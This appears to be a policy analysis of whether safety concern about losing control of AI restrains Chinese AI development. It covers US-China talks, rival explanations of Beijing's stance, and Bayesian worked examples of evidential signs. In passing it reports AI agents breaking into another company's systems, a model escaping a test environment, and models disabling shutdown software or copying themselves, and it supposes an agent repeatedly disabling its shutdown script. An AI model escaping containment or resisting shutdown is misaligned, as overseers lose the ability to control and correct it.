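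A working channel between Beijing and Washington would still be useful. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. If a Chinese agent escaped in the same way and entered an American power company's network, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack, and a call from Beijing could prevent a crisis. But the call would come after the agent had escaped. The channel therefore belongs with the monitoring and emergency systems that Xi has asked for since 2025, and it does not require any developer to restrain development.

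Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to build modest arrangements, starting with ones on cyberattacks and biological misuse. It includes arrangements on loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China launched its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. It includes 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes Beijing's offer to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. The Straits Times reported that Singapore was considering an invitation to join.

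That offer does not mention loss of control, and it is unclear whether the organisation's founding agreement covers the subject. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Its foreign minister also said that keeping human judgment and control over AI was the top priority, so members could in principle ask the organisation to work on both access and control. But countries that joined to get access to AI are unlikely to press China to develop it more slowly.

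### Why did Beijing refuse?

Beijing may not take the danger seriously. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (Council on Foreign Relations), McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that only pressure through export controls will change its calculations. SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds that Chinese officials worry most about the Party's control over information and social order. It finds little evidence in the Chinese military's public doctrine that anyone favours restraint. It also notes the AI+ plan's targets, which leave little time for caution: adoption of AI agents and smart devices is meant to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

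A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says China's leaders are considering AI safety but "haven't made up their mind". That is more believable than indifference or a display for foreigners. Indifference would explain the quick rejection and the shortage of binding rules, but not why Xi brought up human control beside a president who had said that morning that he wanted to leave AI as it was. Xi may have been speaking to the rest of the world, since the phrase lets Beijing pose as the responsible power. But TC260 wrote its framework for Chinese developers, which makes it an unlikely way to impress foreigners.

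Alternatively, Beijing may see the danger but regard a pause as a way to make the American lead permanent. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China would not jeopardise after spending years narrowing the gap. American officials have given Beijing reason to be suspicious. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* quotes Bessent as saying that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", and Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

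This explanation fits the refusal, the framework and the willingness to talk, but it accounts less well for what Beijing has not done. Beijing does not appear to have answered Amodei by proposing a fairer slowdown of its own. It also has not set a domestic danger threshold that would apply only once a Chinese model reached the frontier, even though such a threshold would not lock in an American lead.

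Beijing may also be bargaining over chips. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who expect Beijing to use safety talks as a pretext to complain about export controls. It accepts that they may be right, but says China has paid more attention to AI's risks as the technology has advanced.

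Bargaining would explain why Beijing keeps the subject open but refuses to commit itself. Two events count against this explanation. Beijing had itself blocked imports of Nvidia chips earlier in the year, so it does not want American chips on just any terms. And Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety on 19 November, the day the new American rule on overseas data centres took effect. If Beijing were bargaining hard, it might have withheld even that call, although the dialogue had little in it that was worth holding back.

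Fear of a permanent American lead accounts for most of what Beijing did. The desire for chips may be part of the same fear.

### A worried follower can still refuse

In this example with invented numbers, a leader and a follower agree that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 10% if they keep racing and 2% if they freeze now. Both score a catastrophe at −100. Without a catastrophe, the follower scores 30 for catching up and 0 for staying behind, while the leader scores 30 for keeping its lead and 0 for losing it. If they keep racing, the follower has a 50% chance of catching up.

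For the follower, racing is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0.5 × 30, or 3.5. Freezing is worth 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0, or −2.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Follower's expected score | Leader's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 10% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Freeze now | 2% | −2 | 27.4 |
| Let the follower draw level, then freeze | 4% | 24.8 | −4 |

The follower refuses a freeze even though it believes one would remove four fifths of the danger. It would change its mind only if it put the risk of racing above about 15%. A refusal therefore shows that the follower's fear is limited compared with how much it minds being behind, but not that it has no fear. The follower would gladly accept a freeze once it had caught up, but the leader would turn that down.

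A deal is possible because the leader gains about 24 points from an immediate freeze and the follower loses only 5.5. The leader could offer something in return for the follower's consent, such as lower tariffs. Chips would be an awkward offer because they would make it easier for the follower to break the freeze later, though a follower that asked for them could still be sincere about the danger. Each side would also want proof that the other had stopped, and a freeze that the leader could secretly break would be worth even less to the follower.

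The example is badly wrong on one point, because it predicts that the leader will want a freeze and Washington did not want one. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" and attempts to constrain the technology a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules in Shenzhen.

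Trump's administration presumably puts the danger much lower than 10%, expects to widen its lead, or wants the growth that better AI would bring, which the example leaves out. Trump and the Chinese state press each said a slowdown would benefit the other side. So nobody knows what Beijing would do if the United States offered to stop first.

### Chinese voices for cooperation

Several Chinese specialists want more than their government has agreed to. Tang Jie of Zhipu has gone furthest among company leaders. He wants cooperation on recursive self-improvement that guarantees safety "for not just one country, but for all the world", according to Thorbecke. Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC, an agency that mainly promotes growth, called AI safety "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone".

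Academics have been more specific. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to report incidents. She worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. In an essay that her research centre, Tsinghua CISS, republished in September, she urged both governments to move quickly. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants them to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command and to assess cross-border dangers such as loss of control over AI agents.

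Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants China and the United States to exchange safety tests and incident reports, but on equal terms. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes similar irritation among other Chinese experts, who ask why a country without a basic federal AI law should lead the conversation on safety.

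The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, came closest to Amodei's view of the danger. In May it warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. Like the others, it asked for cooperation rather than slower development.

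## Which observable signs would show that safety concern restrains development?

The clearest sign would be a Chinese laboratory losing business because of fear of losing control of its model. For example, officials might order the laboratory to hold the model back for that reason, and keep the order in force while rivals took its customers. No such case is publicly known. Outsiders mostly see speeches and voluntary frameworks, which would look much the same whether or not the concern restrained development.

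### How much a sign should change a reader's mind

A sign is informative if it is much more likely when concern restrains development than when it does not. Another speech about human control is weak evidence either way, because leaders would almost certainly give such speeches if they were holding laboratories back out of fear, and probably would if they only wanted foreign goodwill.

In an invented example, a reader initially sees a 20% chance that concern restrains development. She thinks the chance that the CAC will add a loss-of-control test to its filing process within two years is 60% if concern does restrain development and 20% if it doesn't. Out of 100 such cases, concern would restrain development in 20, and the CAC would add the test in 12 of those. It would also add the test for some other reason in 16 of the remaining 80. If the CAC does add the test, her estimate should therefore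 rise to about 43%, because concern restrains development in 12 of the 28 cases with a test.

She puts the probability of another speech by a leader at 0.8 if China is restrained and 0.6 if it isn't. The speech comes in 16 of the 20 restrained Chinas and 48 of the other 80, so hearing it raises her belief only to 16 out of 64, or 25%. A restrained China is more likely to produce the speech than the test, but the speech is much weaker evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is three to one for the test and four to three for the speech.

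The same method shows what to make of a sign that fails to appear.

| Sign within two years | Probability if concern restrains development | Probability if it doesn't | Belief if the sign appears | Belief if it doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leader's speech on human control | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 11% |
| A loss-of-control test in the filing process | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% | 11% |
| A published order that stops a model over loss of control | 0.05 | 0.002 | 86% | 19% |

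A published stop order would be nearly conclusive evidence that safety concern restrains development. The absence of one so far is very weak evidence against restraint, because such orders would be rare even if China took the danger seriously. Another speech about human control would add little, but if leaders stopped mentioning the subject altogether, that would be some evidence against restraint.

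The probabilities are judgements, and people tend to neglect the second in each pair. A reader can estimate it by listing the other reasons for the same act and checking how often Beijing has acted on them before.

Repeated statements can also mislead a reader, because Chinese officials copy approved phrases from one text to the next. If she treated each speech as fresh evidence and multiplied the odds by four thirds each time, ten speeches would take her from 20% to 82%, which is absurd. TC260 put Xi's wording about keeping AI "always under human control" into one of the principles of its September 2026 framework. This shows that the drafters had read the speech, and she should count the phrase once.

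### Costly, specific and lasting

An act is better evidence of restraint if it requires a sacrifice, because a government that only wants to look careful will choose acts that require little. China's technology crackdown of 2020–22 is an example of restraint that required a large one. As Singer and Sheehan recount, the authorities suspended the share sale of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. The authorities also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry. The reasons had nothing to do with runaway AI, but these actions made it clear that Beijing was serious, without any need to interpret speeches.

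A new control on AI companies would be stronger evidence of safety concern if officials imposed it while growth was weak and Chinese laboratories were behind, when they would have most reason to leave the companies alone. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing has tightened control when it felt technologically strong and the economy was healthy, and loosened it when the economy was weak and Chinese AI companies lagged. The crackdown fits this pattern, since growth rebounded to 8.4% in 2021. A new control during a boom could therefore reflect the same pattern rather than safety concern. Singer and Sheehan leave open what Beijing will do when AI companies are strong but the economy is weak, as in 2025.

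Specific acts help rule out censorship, data protection and trade policy as the motive. TC260's framework calls for timely measures against risks to human survival but doesn't specify which test results should trigger them, so officials could claim to have followed it whatever they did.

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is clearly about AI rather than dissent, so it deserves more weight than an ordinary speech. But the article does not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. If the probability of such an article was 0.5 with restraint and 0.25 without, its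 publication would raise a 20% belief in restraint to 33%.

It is harder to judge early on whether an act will last. Chinese regulators have softened strict drafts before, so a draft threshold is much weaker evidence than a final one, and a final one is weaker evidence than its first use against a company that objects. Company promises also take time to judge, because a developer can break a promise or hold back without having made one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it postponed a training run.

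### Nine signs to look for

| Sign | What to look for | Where it would appear | What else could cause it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding capability threshold | A rule naming a test result at which a developer must stop or wait | CAC or State Council website, TC260 drafts | Export limits on the strongest models | None known |
| Loss-of-control tests in the filing process | A compulsory test of shutdown or self-copying, with a pass mark | A revision of the 2025 generative AI standard | Fear of hackers taking over agents | Not among the 31 risks in the standard |
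| Official order that stops a model | A named model, with loss of control as the reason | CAC notice, company statement, press reports | Censorship, data leaks, export limits | None known; officials restricted OpenClaw over data security |
| Training pause | A halted or postponed run at a laboratory that has the chips for it | Company announcement, system card | Technical failure, lack of money or data | None known at a Chinese laboratory |
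| Safety share in state support | A minimum share of grants or computing power for research on control | Calls for research proposals, terms of computing vouchers | New labels on cybersecurity or content work | None known |
| Penalties | A fine or suspension for skipping a loss-of-control test or hiding the result | CAC enforcement notices | A content or data offence in the same case | None known |
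| Regulator able to test frontier models | One body with skilled testers, access before launch and the power to refuse | Notices of government reorganisation, budgets | Cyber defence, or the need for a counterpart in talks with Washington | No body has both the skill and the authority |
| Company policy that survives a costly case | Weights that a developer withholds while rivals publish theirs | Model card, download sites | The wish to sell access | Untested; DeepSeek published its policy only on 3 December |
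| Independent monitors inside laboratories | Outsiders who can watch training and report what they see | Regulations, company governance documents | Guarding secrets or checking political loyalty | No known proposal |

"None known" is weak evidence that none exist, particularly for penalties and grant conditions. A fine on a small developer might appear only on a provincial website, and a safety requirement could be in the detailed terms of a grant.

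A capability threshold would count as a sign of restraint only if it also restricted a laboratory's own use of a model that failed, because an export rule would still let companies in China use the model.

A filing test also needs a pass mark to restrain development. If the CAC asked developers to report how often a model resisted shutdown but accepted any answer, it would learn something useful without holding any developer back. The best evidence of restraint would be a company that failed the test, retrained its model and launched late. A voluntary test is weaker evidence, because companies have a commercial reason to run one. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that companies that follow the framework voluntarily can win more trust from customers (杭州网 carries the interview).

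A regulator with real testing ability would be the sign that takes longest to fake, because training the staff takes years and laboratories have to give them access. According to Asia Society, the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024. Chinese technical institutes do not appear to have comparable classified testing arrangements with the security services. The regulator would also need the power to block a release, which even the American testers lack.

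Small bureaucratic details could show a regulator gaining authority before anyone announces it. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order in which agencies sign a Chinese regulation partly reflects their influence, and that the NDRC's place as second signatory of the 2023 generative AI rule reflected its growing influence. If a body that tests models began to sign rules near the top of the list, it would probably have gained some power over releases. Asia Society is also watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese team for the AI talks with Washington. His inclusion would suggest that officials wanted his advice on frontier risks, but they would give up nothing by including him, so it would be weak evidence of restraint, closer to a speech.

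Monitors inside laboratories are an American idea that Anthropic has promoted. In September, The Straits Times reported that China had not proposed them, although its standards let developers commission outside assessments. Monitors would be easy to misread in China, where officials might place people inside a company to protect state secrets. Their duties would matter more than their presence, because someone who can read training logs serves a different purpose from someone who checks staff passports.

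The company policy is the sign most likely to be tested soon. In their survey of earlier research, Zhang and colleagues report that pausing is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own rules. DeepSeek gives up little by following the policy while its models stay below the level at which the policy's strictest conditions apply. The test will come when the ethics committee has to choose between following the policy and allowing a release that customers are waiting for.

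### Signs that would count against restraint

A reader who looks only for signs of restraint will find some eventually. She should also decide in advance what would lower her belief.

The clearest sign that safety concern does not restrain development would be a developer publishing the weights of a model that had failed the developer's own loss-of-control test. If the probability of such a release is 10% with restraint and 40% without it, seeing one would lower the probability that concern restrains development from 20% to about 6%. The evidence against restraint would be stronger if the regulator knew the test result and still approved the model's public launch.

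Official support for AI that improves itself would also be evidence against restraint if it came without conditions on control. Some companies already want such systems. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu hopes to make its next model "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These statements of ambition are no better evidence than the leaders' warnings. A state grant that funded self-training without requiring a way to stop it would be much stronger evidence.

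A regulator might also do nothing after a serious incident. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment in August 2026. The Straits Times reported the case in an article about China's precautions but mentioned no official Chinese response. The test took place in a foreign laboratory, so Beijing could reasonably leave it to the company. Inaction would be harder to excuse if an agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and copied itself to a commercial data centre, because a government that was ready to restrain developers would surely do so then.

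Some discouraging signs are only weak evidence that safety concern does not restrain development. If DeepSeek's next model card lacks the safety summary that the company promised in its policy, DeepSeek may have abandoned the policy or may just be late with the paperwork. TC260's description of innovation as the "first priority" is also weak evidence. Officials can call for growth as easily as for caution, so both kinds of statement deserve equal skepticism.

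### Restraint that nobody sees

Chinese officials often give companies instructions by phone or in meetings, and a private request to delay a model might leave no public record. They have already controlled DeepSeek quietly for other reasons, and the public learned of it from journalists. In 2025, according to reports that Singer and Sheehan cite, the authorities in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets.

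Those measures were meant to protect DeepSeek's technology and people, and keeping headhunters away may have helped the company. But they show that officials can control a leading laboratory without publishing a rule. According to a legal study mentioned by Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese government makes AI policy while also investing in AI companies, supplying them, buying from them and regulating them. An official at a state fund could ask for a delay as easily as one at the CAC. Singer and Sheehan add that developers may hesitate to depart from norms the Party has only implied, so a laboratory might hold back before anyone asked.

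The September quarrel over Dario Amodei's essay may have made quiet restraint more likely. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, reports that some influential members of China's AI policy community have privately expressed interest in pacing, even though the foreign ministry and state media attacked the proposal. An official who liked the idea would find it easier to quietly ask a laboratory for a few more weeks of testing than to publicly defend something the *Global Times* had called a "Cold War script".

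There are reasons to doubt that Beijing often restrains AI companies in secret. It wants other countries to see it as responsible, and publicizing a well-chosen example of restraint would help. A secret order also deters only the company that receives it. On the other hand, announcing an order would reveal that a celebrated Chinese model was hard to control, which might put off foreign customers.

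The United States also keeps parts of its testing secret. Asia Society describes an American executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of frontier models. Developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government testing before release, but the public can't see what level of ability makes a model eligible. If China did the same, outsiders might never learn that a Chinese threshold existed.

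Secrecy makes the absence of reported delays nearly worthless as evidence, but a confirmed delay is as strong evidence as it would be without secrecy. Suppose the probability that officials privately delay a model, apparently over loss of control, is 0.6 if concern restrains development and 0.2 if it doesn't. If every such delay became public, hearing of none would lower a 20% belief that concern restrains development to 11%. If outsiders learn of only one in four, whatever the real reason for the delay, hearing of none lowers that belief only to 18%. Hearing of one raises it to 43% in either case.

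However, it does not make restraint more likely, because a laboratory can conceal an escaped agent or a failed shutdown test as easily as a cautious delay, and has more reason to. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results. Those results could have reassured the company, or they could have alarmed it without changing what it did.

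### Where hidden restraint might leave traces

Delays are the easiest sign to spot but the hardest to interpret, because they can have causes other than safety concern. DeepSeek's R2 model was delayed in 2025, for example, and Singer and Sheehan thought a shortage of high-end chips might be the reason. The pattern of a delay can help narrow down its cause.

- *Several rival companies postpone models in the same week.* An official instruction becomes more likely, though it could concern a political anniversary.
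- *The online service starts on time and only the weights are late.* The worry is probably about publication, which could mean misuse, exports or loss of control.
- *Chatbots appear on schedule and agents do not.* Censorship becomes a poor explanation, since chatbots are the greater risk to it.

The best clue would be how a delayed model differed from its predecessor. Independent testers in China can already compare versions. AsiaOne reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones, although it could still disable the software meant to shut it down. If a future model arrived ten weeks late, answered political questions exactly as its predecessor did and had almost stopped resisting shutdown, someone would probably have spent those weeks working on control.

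Hiring is slower to change and harder to disguise. A company that takes loss of control seriously needs people who can build isolated test environments and monitor agents in them, so its advertisements for these jobs should differ from those for content reviewers. An official at the CAC's data and technology centre said in September that China still lacked routine professional tests of models' safeguards, 央广网 reported. A wave of recruitment at the centre would suggest that the regulator was trying to close this gap, although the new staff could still work on poisoned data rather than loss of control.

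Reuters has already used procurement records to reveal one quiet policy change, by counting scrapped data centre projects. A state institute planning to test dangerous agents would need computers cut off from the internet, and it might have to invite bids for them. A contract for cloud companies to detect models copying themselves would point more specifically to concern about losing control of AI, because there are few other reasons to buy that service. The security ministries can keep their purchases out of public view, so finding no records would be weak evidence that they had bought nothing.

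Leaks can reveal a motive, which the other traces rarely do. They come from investors' meetings, from staff who change jobs and from officials who have lost an argument. The people who leak have an interest in the story. An executive might tell a reporter that safety tests delayed a model when in fact it had performed badly. A leaked document is better evidence than a remark, particularly if it is dated before the delay became public.

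Weak evidence of restraint can add up if it comes from separate sources. In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a laboratory releases its new agent ten weeks late. Delays are common, so this one raises the odds of restraint by only a quarter, which moves a reader's estimate from 20% to 24%. A state institute's tender for an isolated test cluster, published a month earlier, doubles the odds and brings the estimate to 38%. Then a newspaper obtains a memo in which the regulator asks the laboratory to wait because the agent kept disabling its shutdown script. If such a memo is ten times as likely with restraint as without it, the estimate rises to 86%. If the memo had instead complained about the agent's answers on Taiwan, the delay would have had an ordinary explanation, and the estimate should return to roughly 20%.
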